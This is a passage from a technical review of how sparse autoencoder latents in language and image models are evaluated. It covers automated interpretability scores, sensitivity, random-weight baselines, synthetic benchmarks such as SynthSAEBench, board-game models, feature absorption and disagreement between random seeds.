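Fuzzing and simulation give similar rankings because latents are so sparse that simulation mostly requires picking the active tokens. Detection depends less on locating those tokens and more on describing the context correctly. Suppose a latent responds to the word "play" only when the subject is theatre, and the explainer writes "the word play". The judge can do well at fuzzing by approving any mark on that word, but in detection it will wrongly accept passages about children's games. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both fuzzing and detection.

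SAE latents scored much higher than neurons on these tests, even when only the most active neurons on each token counted. This agrees with the blind human ratings. Larger dictionaries also scored higher than smaller ones. The evidence that latents are legible is good, if legible means that a language model can usually write a description that predicts where a latent is active.

### When a latent misses cases

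An explanation can predict when a latent activates and still give the wrong idea of what the latent does. Suppose a researcher tests the explanation "harmful requests" on 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random passages that don't. Using the explanation, a judge correctly classifies 45 of the first group and 48 of the second, for a score of 93%.

Now suppose that the latent is active only on harmful requests, but on just 40% of them. The score is still 93%, because the researcher drew the 50 activating passages from the latent's own activity, which excludes the harmful requests on which it is inactive. Those requests could appear among the 50 random passages, but they are too rare to affect the score much. If the latent is active on one passage in 10,000, then 2.5 passages in 10,000 are harmful requests, and the latent is inactive on 1.5 of them. About one in 130 samples of 50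 random passages would include such a request.

The 93% also depends on the even split between active and inactive passages. The judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 50 random passages, or 4%. Only one in 10,000 ordinary passages activates the latent, so at that rate the judge would raise about 400 false alarms for each passage that does. The score shows that the explanation separates the two groups, but if someone used it to predict when the latent is active in ordinary text, nearly all of their positive predictions would be wrong.

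Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. They collected 15 short snippets that activate a latent, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the latent. They left the written explanation of the latent out of the prompt because, with it, a failure could mean either that the latent misses relevant cases or that the explanation is too broad. In early trials, adding an explanation made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some explanations were too general.

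They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. The correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24.

To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written texts that didn't fit, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with snippets that had activated it, without knowing which texts had failed. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the snippets, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the latent. So most of the failures occurred because the latent didn't activate on texts that fit.

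Most latents did well. Tian and colleagues write that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity", but these were 82 out of 1,347, or 6%. The latent in the example above, with 40% sensitivity, would be among the worst they found. The results probably look better than they otherwise would because the study dropped latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and latents that stopped responding when the surrounding text was cut short. For the million-latent SAEs, this removed up to 79% of the sample, leaving more common and probably simpler latents.

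The other reason is that the new texts imitate the latent's own examples. If a latent labelled "harmful requests" responds only to requests about weapons, its examples will all be about weapons, and GPT-4.1-mini will write more like them. The latent may then score perfectly, even though someone relying on the label would expect it to respond to requests about poison or fraud too. Testing whether a latent responds to everything its label covers requires examples from a source other than the latent.

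Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Larger SAEs did worse in all seven designs that Tian and colleagues tested, including one intended to cope better with large dictionaries. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates instead of a general one on some inputs that the general one should cover. Paulo and colleagues found that larger dictionaries get higher interpretability scores, so a larger SAE can score as more interpretable while its latents fail to activate on more of the inputs their labels suggest.

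### Strong, frequent and rare activity

An explanation's score also depends on which activating passages the explainer and judge see. Explainers often see only the passages that activate a latent most strongly. Suppose a latent responds strongly to chess openings and weakly to games of all kinds. An explainer shown only the strongest passages would answer "chess openings". If the judge is also tested on the strongest passages, that explanation will score very well even though it leaves out most of the latent's activity.

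Paulo and colleagues tested for this on more than 500 latents. They divided each latent's activity into ten bands by strength, and took ten test passages from each band plus 100 that didn't activate the latent. Explanations written from the passages with the strongest activity were good at ruling out inactive passages but missed many weakly active ones. Explanations written from the whole range had better average scores, though some were too broad to be very informative. Neither way of choosing examples is clearly right, but the test passages should cover the whole range, because otherwise narrow explanations look better than they are.

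Asking whether a passage activates a latent is not very informative when the latent is very frequent. If a latent is active on one token in 20, scattered at random, about 81% of 32-token passages contain at least one token that activates it. Forty examples also cover only a tiny part of what such a latent does. Fuzzing suits these latents better because it works token by token. Frequency does not seem to affect whether a latent misses relevant cases, at least among the fairly common latents that Tian and colleagues measured, where the correlation between frequency and sensitivity was −0.06.

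Rare latents often can't be scored. Paulo and colleagues found that 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B were active at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. On text closer to the model's training data, those figures fell to 15% and 1%. An average interpretability score therefore describes only the latents that have enough examples to score.

A latent may also score low because its pattern lies in the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation. It is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those passages have little else in common, so its detection score was only 0.6. To score such a latent, they strengthen it while the model writes, then measure how much more likely the judge finds the explanation after reading the altered text than after reading normal text. They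 compare latents only at the same intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself in a way that is easy to describe.

Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than latents with high ones. Trained SAEs also scored higher than SAEs with random weights, so the scores partly reflect the latents themselves. Some of the latents that seem uninterpretable on the usual tests are probably of this kind.

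### How stable the scores are

An automated score depends on the judge. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller judges gave lower scores, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 70B for the same explanations, though the two judges gave similar results on fuzzing and detection. Scores from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare, especially for simulation. The choice of explainer mattered less once the explainer was large enough, and explanations by Claude, Llama 70B and a person all scored about the same.

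Other parts of the procedure matter even when the judge stays the same. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, used Gemini Flash as the judge throughout, and scored roughly 250 latents at a time from SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the collection of text, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, and the wording of the explanation. For each change they calculated

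variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

Here "within a latent" means the variation in one latent's score when the procedure changes. A value of 1 means that every latent keeps its score. A value near 0 means that the scores of a single latent vary so much that they can't distinguish it from the others. By the convention van der Ben and colleagues follow, anything under 0.5 is poor. The table gives the value for Pythia and then for Apertus. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance.)

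| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Scores can reasonably vary between collections of text, because a latent for programming code will look different on Wikipedia. That reason doesn't apply to two samples of the same text. But for simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring latents on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Someone who studies a latent because it topped a single ranking may therefore have picked one that scored well by chance.

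Averages over many latents were steadier. Mean detection scores for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. The broad finding that SAE latents are easier to explain than neurons is therefore still reasonably well supported, since it rests on averages and a large gap. Small gaps between SAE designs are less reliable. In the Pythia simulation scores, which examples were sampled accounted for 59% of the variance, and the SAE design for less than 7%. One design scored moderately lower than another on simulation but almost the same on fuzzing.

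These values could be low partly because the latents in the sample were about equally easy to explain, leaving little real difference to detect. The sample could also explain why fuzzing was unreliable here even though it came closest to human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. A score with a reliability of 0.25 normally can't correlate above about 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with anything else, but Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69. A difference in the judge, the prompts or the mix of latents must explain the conflict, but nobody has worked out which.

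Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers repeat the scoring on several random draws before comparing SAEs. If the ratio above is under 0.5, or if the best-scoring latents on two draws overlap less than twice as much as chance predicts, researchers shouldn't base a claim on the scores alone. They also want every paper to report its text, its sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer. Their list should also include the judge, because scores change so much with the choice of judge.

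### Latents from untrained models

Repeating a test can show that its scores are stable, but not what they are evidence of. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, examined this by scoring SAEs for models that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs on several versions of each model:

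- the normal trained model;
- the model at the very start of its training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the original token embeddings kept (the vectors that stand for each token when it enters the model);
- a control, in which each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so that the trained model had no consistent input to work with.

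They then scored 100 latents from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and judge. In Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained ones. Results were similar with detection scoring and with SAEs trained on ten times as much text.

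The latents in a random model suggest why. One responds to the word "tasks", another to "small", and another to "Stark", whether in Tony Stark or Starkville. Random weights still turn the same token into the same vector each time, and the SAE can find that vector. Latents that respond to a single word are among the easiest to explain.

Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens to measure how far latents went beyond single words. Entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to only one token. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents responded to many different words yet still had explanations that predicted their activity well. In random models, entropy stayed low, and latents that responded to more words were harder to explain. The average score didn't show these differences between trained and random models.

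Heap and colleagues also discuss why random networks have such structure. Text may already consist of many sparse features in superposition. If an input is x = Dz, where z is a long, mostly zero list of feature strengths, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The output has the same sparse list z, with the directions in WD instead of D. In toy experiments, random layers with a ReLU also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains the results for language models.

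The paper's claim has narrowed. In January 2025 its title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which readers could take as a verdict on SAEs. In the revised version, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, Heap and colleagues focus on the metrics, which they call useful but insufficient. They state that their result does not mean SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models. In defence of SAEs, they add that a random network does perform a simple computation, passing on which token it received, and that the SAE may be describing that computation faithfully.

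However, Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automated scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small models. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare or tied to a single token.

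The narrower reading seems right. The control shows that the judge doesn't give high scores to latents with no pattern, and latents for single words in a random model are interpretable. But being able to explain these latents doesn't mean that they show what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov and colleagues, makes a related comparison by keeping parts of the SAE random instead of the model.

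A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that the scores depend little on the quality of the SAE. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. It explained much less of the variance and recovered much less of the loss than their standard SAE, but its interpretability scores were about the same.

### Using human labels instead of explanations

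If people label in advance which inputs contain a concept, researchers don't have to choose test cases based on the latent's own activations. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Their labels came from a collection of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, such as a striped belly, and a collection of everyday scenes with the objects listed.

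For each attribute, they look for the latent whose activity best matches the labels. They measure the match with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of images activating the latent that have the attribute, and recall is the share of images with the attribute that activate the latent. The latent for harmful requests had a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%, so its F1 would be about 0.57. The same latent scored 93% on detection.

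Because an SAE may spread one attribute over several latents, the evaluation also scores groups of up to three latents. The first latent is the one that matches the attribute best, and the next is the one that best matches the images the first missed. No more latents are added once another would not improve the F1. These groups matched the labels better than single latents for every kind of SAE, but all of them still fell well short of simple classifiers trained on the labels.

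A match could also arise because two things tend to appear together, such as a bird's belly pattern and the branch it sits on. So Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a spotted breast instead of a plain one, and checked the results by hand. Their second score is the average change in the latents matched to the added attribute minus the average change in those matched to the removed one. If the latents respond correctly to every edit, the score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the everyday scenes, where the edits only remove objects.

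They then compared trained SAEs with an SAE that had random weights and with random activations. Both of their own scores dropped clearly in the two random conditions, and the score based on edited pictures fell almost to zero. Three existing metrics did less well:

- One, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, hardly changed.
- Another, based on how well latents predict labelled attributes, separated trained from random SAEs for the everyday scenes but not for the birds.
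- A third, which checks whether images that were close together in the original model remain close in the SAE, gave the SAE with random weights a higher score than the trained ones.

The study didn't include detection or fuzzing among its metrics, so it doesn't show whether scores from a language model judge would have passed. Its test also differs slightly from that of Heap and colleagues, because the image models were all trained and only the SAE was random. An SAE for a random image model might still match some of the labels.

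Matching latents to labels gives no credit to a latent for something nobody annotated, however clear it is, and a large dictionary has more chances to match a label by luck. Klotz and colleagues correct for luck by subtracting the score of a random SAE of the same size. Even after this correction, matches to the labels often improved as dictionaries grew, while responses to the edited pictures got worse. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the match kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries had latents that correlated with an attribute in ordinary photographs but didn't respond properly when the attribute itself changed.

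## Checking learned features against known ones

People wrote the labels for the bird photographs, and nobody knows whether CLIP divides birds up in the same way. To test correctness, the claim that latents are the model's own features, researchers need a list of those features to compare the latents against. They have obtained such lists in three settings: artificial data generated from features they chose, models that play board games, and narrow language tasks where they can build a dictionary from labelled examples. The lists are less certain in settings closer to an ordinary language model.

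### Matching latents to features

Researchers usually compare a latent with a known feature by taking the cosine similarity of their directions, which is the dot product of the two vectors after each is scaled to length 1. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A given similarity is stronger evidence of a match in a space with more dimensions. In the pentagon, every direction in the plane lies within 36 degrees of one of the five arrows, so even a random latent has a similarity of at least 0.81 with some feature. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so 0.8 is strong evidence of a match.

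The score also depends on how researchers pair latents with features. Suppose a model has two perpendicular features, A and B, and an SAE learns two copies of A. The average similarity is 1 if researchers match each latent to its nearest feature, but 0.5 if they match each feature to its nearest latent, because no latent matches B. A stricter rule pairs latents and features one to one, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible. The average similarity over those pairs is called the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC.

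A latent can point in the right direction and still be active at the wrong times. Researchers therefore also treat each latent as a detector for its matched feature and calculate precision and recall, as in the test on bird photographs. If a latent points exactly along A but is active on only half of the inputs that contain A, its similarity is 1 and its recall is 50%.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

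The synthetic experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. The setup favored the SAEs because their 3,200 latents and target L0 of 20 matched the data, and the features occurred independently.

The experiments compared TopK SAEs with three other designs. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE divides its latents into nested groups. The first group has to reconstruct the input by itself, then the first two together, and so on. This encourages the early latents to learn general features.

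In the simpler experiment, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the other experiment, the features' frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs down to about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the common ones that account for most of the variance.

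An SAE can explain most of the variance with wrong directions because, with 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, some set of 20 will add up to roughly the right vector. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for such substitutes. Their result shows that variance explained is not a valid test of correctness, even when the data fit an SAE's assumptions perfectly.

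### SynthSAEBench

Real features are unlikely to be independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a larger synthetic test with some of the structure they expected in language models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

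About two thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 family trees. A child can be active only when its parent is, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog, and at most one child of each parent is active at a time. Feature frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%, and features have weak random correlations with each other. About 34 features are active at once.

SynthSAEBench recommends an SAE with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features to find. Precision and recall are averaged over latents, and MCC over 4,096 pairs, so an SAE could score perfectly and still miss three quarters of the features. At this size, the benchmark tests whether the latents match real features, but not how many of the features the SAE finds.

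Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but they reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but scored poorly on both MCC and F1. These SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. In a smaller space, where features overlapped more, they explained more of the variance but matched the features less well, because they had learned to exploit the overlaps.

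A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision for every SAE design. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels did better than any SAE, with an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because they had labels and a detection threshold tuned for each feature, while a latent counted as active at any value above zero. The comparison also used the 4,096 most frequent features, which may not be the ones the latents matched. Still, the classifiers' results show that the information was present in the activations and easy to read.

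An SAE with fewer latents than features can lower its error by blending several features into one latent, so part of the failure comes from the dictionary being too small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and call it the problem to solve, because SAEs for language models also have too few latents.

### Two rankings of the same designs

Korznikov and colleagues later ran their own four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by the average similarity of nearest matches and tried two values of L0.

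| Design | Variance explained, L0 of 20 and 100 | Average similarity, L0 of 20 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.64, 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84, 0.89 | 0.44, 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80, 0.89 | 0.32, 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77, 0.84 | 0.31, 0.38 |

This ranking conflicts with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's over Matryoshka, which came first in their experiments and last here. TopK's first place doesn't contradict their ranking, because they hadn't tested plain TopK. The results also differ on whether good reconstruction goes with good recovery. At an L0 of 20, the designs rank in the same order in both columns of this table, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the best reconstruction went with poor recovery.

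Neither paper explains the reversal, but the matching rule is unlikely to be the main cause. Nearest-match scores should be at least as high as one-to-one scores if both average over the same items, yet they are far lower. BatchTopK scores 0.32 and 0.49 in the table, while *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports an MCC of about 0.72 for BatchTopK with 4,096 latents on nearly the same data. Too high an L0 doesn't explain the reversal either, since every design in the table did better at an L0 of 100 than at 20, even though only about 34 features are active.

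The remaining differences are the size of the dictionaries and how each team trained them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings for synthetic data. They also gave Matryoshka SAEs an extra loss to revive dead latents, which had hurt their performance at low L0. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own synthetic experiments. I expect training accounts for much of the gap, but nobody has run the comparison that would show it.

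The ranking of designs can change even under one scoring rule. On a version of SynthSAEBench with 1,536 dimensions, Vafaii and colleagues found an MCC of 0.74 for JumpReLU, about 0.67 for Matryoshka and about 0.64 for BatchTopK. These rankings therefore compare particular training recipes and are weak evidence about which design is best in general. Both teams agree that no design recovers all the features when their frequencies vary, and that we can't tell from variance explained which features an SAE has found.

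### Learning the dictionary and using it

An SAE has to learn a dictionary and infer which of its entries are active in each input. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) investigates which of these two steps goes wrong.

In compressed sensing, if k of n features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed to recover them grows in proportion to k ln(n/k). For 100 active features out of a million, this comes to about 920 dimensions. A linear readout would need about 20,000, which is more than most language models have.

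The same formula, which ignores a constant factor, gives about 210 dimensions for SynthSAEBench, well below its 768. It gives 102 for the experiments in *Sanity Checks*, which used a space of 100 dimensions, so that test was close to the limit of what is possible. But TopK found nearly all the directions when every feature was equally common, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the other three designs' poor results.

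Barin-Pacela and colleagues used synthetic data with some combinations of features held back from training. An SAE might see features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, and then face 1 and 3 together in the test. They compared three arrangements:

- An ordinary SAE did badly on the new combinations.
- The same SAE's dictionary, with its encoder replaced by FISTA, a slower algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination for each input, also did badly.
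- FISTA with the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly at every size tested.

The main problem was therefore the SAE's dictionary rather than its encoder. Many of the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong, and better inference can't correct them. Engels and colleagues had similarly found that in Gemma 2, a better search over the same dictionary hardly reduced the unpredictable part of the error. An older method of dictionary learning, which alternates between inferring the active features and updating the directions, found better dictionaries in small problems but also failed when there were many features.

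Vafaii and colleagues argue that learning directions can't be fully separated from inferring what is active, because an SAE learns its directions from its own estimates of what is active. Their method, BeFOND (October 2026), changes how both are done. It infers what is active by repeatedly revising its estimates, and latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. They compare this to finding wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely, and the sprinkler becomes less likely because rain already explains the grass. They prove that an encoder that takes one dot product for each latent and then applies a fixed function can't generally reproduce this inference when directions overlap.

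BeFOND also rescales updates to compensate for the slow learning of rare features. In ordinary training, a latent's direction improves at a rate proportional to how often the latent is active, so a feature present on one input in 1,000 is learned a hundred times more slowly than one present on one in ten.

On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND had a higher MCC at every level of overlap than all the designs Vafaii and colleagues compared it with. In the most crowded version, with 256 dimensions, letting latents suppress one another raised MCC from 0.28 to 0.69, while BatchTopK scored 0.49 and JumpReLU 0.56. With 16,384 latents, one for each feature, BeFOND was also best at detecting the rarest quarter of the features.

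This is progress on the problem that Barin-Pacela and colleagues identified, though it needs independent replication. David Chanin, who built SynthSAEBench, co-wrote the BeFOND paper, and the team tuned BeFOND's settings on this kind of data. Training BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long as training BatchTopK on the same number of examples.

### From synthetic data to language models

Synthetic tests are more informative when an SAE fails them than when it passes. The synthetic data matches what SAEs assume, because its features are single directions and its activations are sparse sums of them. If an SAE design can't find the features there, we have little reason to trust it on a language model, where the same assumptions may be false. And if SAEs fail even when the linear representation hypothesis is true, their failures on language models don't show that it is false. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso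 go further and conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and not in the hypothesis. That doesn't follow for language models, where the SAEs could be flawed and the hypothesis could also be false.

Success on synthetic data shows less than failure does. It shows only that a method can find features if they are like the synthetic ones in kind and about as numerous and overlapping. Nobody knows the right settings for a language model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to simulate. Their test reproduces several patterns already seen in language models, such as Matryoshka's combination of poor reconstruction and good latents. They count this in the test's favour, but they knew about these patterns when they built it. A method that did well on synthetic data first and on language models afterwards would be better evidence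 for the test.

TopK didn't pass that test. Although it succeeded in *Sanity Checks*, its trained SAEs had no clear advantage on a language model over versions with partly random weights. BeFOND has done somewhat better. On Gemma 2 2B, its best single latents detected labelled concepts with 78.9% accuracy at the largest size, compared with 77.4% for the best ordinary design trained on the same data. Its lead was larger on a test of changing one attribute of a subject without disturbing others, where it scored 0.83 to 0.75. However, these tests measure usefulness and don't show whether BeFOND found Gemma's own features.

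### Board games and a sentence task

Board games allow researchers to test SAEs on networks that learned their own representations. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello from written records of games. The models were never given the board position, but earlier work had shown that they represent it internally. The game record determines the position after every move, so researchers can check whether a latent is active exactly when, for example, a white knight is on f3. For chess, 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece give 768 such properties.

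They used two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage takes the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each property and averages these values across properties. Board reconstruction selects the latents that are at least 95% precise for some property, then measures how well they predict the whole board in new games. The second score is useful because it can combine several narrow latents. If one latent detects the knight on f3 only in the opening and another detects it only later, neither has high recall, but together they can place the knight.

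SAEs did much better on trained models than on random ones, but fell well short of linear probes trained on the board positions. This is evidence that the SAEs did not recover all of the model's features, though the size of the gap is hard to interpret because researchers chose which board properties to test.

The known features can be defined in the wrong terms, as happened with models trained on Othello games. Early linear probes did badly at reading the board when they were trained to detect black and white pieces. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes worked well when trained to detect the current player's pieces and the opponent's. Someone checking a correct dictionary against black and white labels would have judged it wrong.

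In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a reference set of features for checking learned ones on one task in an ordinary language model, GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier research had worked out much of how GPT-2 Small does this. The relevant attributes are the two names and the order in which they appear.

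"Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control" builds a supervised dictionary from known attributes, such as having Mary as the recipient. For each attribute, it averages the activations for all sentences that share it and subtracts the overall average, which gives a direction for that attribute. The paper then checks that the dictionary can reproduce the activations, that people can interpret it, and that editing an attribute with it changes GPT-2's answer as intended. The last check matters most for correctness because it shows that the model uses these directions.

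SAEs found interpretable latents for the task but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary, especially when they were trained on ordinary web text. Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE can miss an attribute the model uses because another attribute in the same place has slightly larger activations, which they call occlusion. SAEs can also split a simple two-way attribute, such as which name comes first, into many latents that are harder to interpret. The supervised dictionary is a fair standard for this task, but building it took labels and a good understanding of the task, which researchers lack for most of what a language model does.

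### Feature splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces a general latent with several narrower ones, such as replacing a latent for mathematics with latents for algebra and geometry. This feature splitting isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model may represent both the general subject and its branches. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied feature absorption, which is more clearly a fault because the general latent appears to remain but fails to activate on some of its inputs, where a more specific latent activates instead.

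"A is for Absorption" checked SAE latents against the first letters of words, because the correct answer is known for every word and language models know how words are spelled. One latent in a Gemma 2 2B SAE seemed to respond to words beginning with S. It activated on most of them but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" had absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

The sparsity penalty rewards this. Suppose "starts with S" and "the word short" are perpendicular features of length 1. Both are active whenever the word is "short". The table compares two ways for an SAE to rebuild their sum.

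| Latents active on "short" | L0 | L1 penalty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for S and one for "short" | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| One that combines both | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Because the word "short" always starts with S, a single latent that combines the "short" and "starts with S" features is just as accurate as two separate latents and incurs a lower sparsity penalty. The same reasoning applies whenever one feature implies another, so more data alone won't prevent this merging.

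Some of the checks above also fail to detect absorption. The S latent still points in exactly the right direction and is never active on a word with another first letter; only its recall is too low. The combined latent has a similarity of 0.71 with each of the two features, so a threshold of 0.8 would count it as matching neither.

To find absorption, Chanin and colleagues first train a linear probe to detect each first letter. They then pick the latent that detects the letter best, adding others only if they clearly improve detection, which catches ordinary splitting. Next, they look for words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the chosen latents. On those words, they search for another active latent whose direction overlaps with the probe's and whose removal makes the model worse at naming the letter. Finding one shows that the missing information has moved to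 that latent and that the model uses it there.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption across hundreds of SAEs, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't remove it. The test is limited because first letters are an unusually tidy kind of feature and the method depends on a good probe. But a latent that fails to fire on some cases of its feature would be a poor monitor for something like deception.

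### Whether there is one correct list

All these tests assume a list of true features. If language models have one, and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched their latents by similarity. When the SAEs had 131,000 latents and were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, they shared only about 30% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose found such differences in three language models and several SAE designs. They conclude that people should treat an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a universal list of the features the model uses.

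Their results are also consistent with a single true list of features. If a layer has many millions of features, two SAEs could each find a different part of the list, and every latent in both could be correct. Or the SAEs could fail to find the list, as in the synthetic experiments, where a true list existed by design. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results that a dictionary can be uniquely recovered from its outputs if the data are sparse and varied enough. Under those conditions, disagreement between seeds would reflect poor training.

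Agreement between seeds wouldn't prove correctness either, because two SAEs can make the same mistake. For example, the sparsity penalty pushes every SAE towards absorption. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, but in *Sanity Checks*, TopK SAEs recovered more true features than any other design.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use "canonical units" to mean a unique, complete list of features that don't break down further. They compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had missed something. Others could only replace latents the smaller SAE already had.

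They then trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents, to see whether those latents could be broken down further. A latent for Einstein split into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people. If the larger SAE's latents are combinations of simpler ones, making the dictionary bigger doesn't lead towards basic units.

The evidence of missing features is stronger than the evidence about parts. A model might have a separate direction for Einstein that lies close to the directions for scientists and Germany because these often occur together. The second SAE would then find the same parts, even if the model treats Einstein as a single feature. To tell which is true, researchers would have to show whether later layers respond to Einstein as a whole or only to the parts. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, unless someone finds a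 different method that produces canonical units.

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind questioned the strong feature hypothesis in a 2024 essay, *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*. This hypothesis holds that features represented as directions are all there is to a model, so a complete list of the directions and their connections would fully describe it. Smith argues that researchers have good evidence for the weak hypothesis, that models represent many features as directions, but often proceed as if they had established the strong one.

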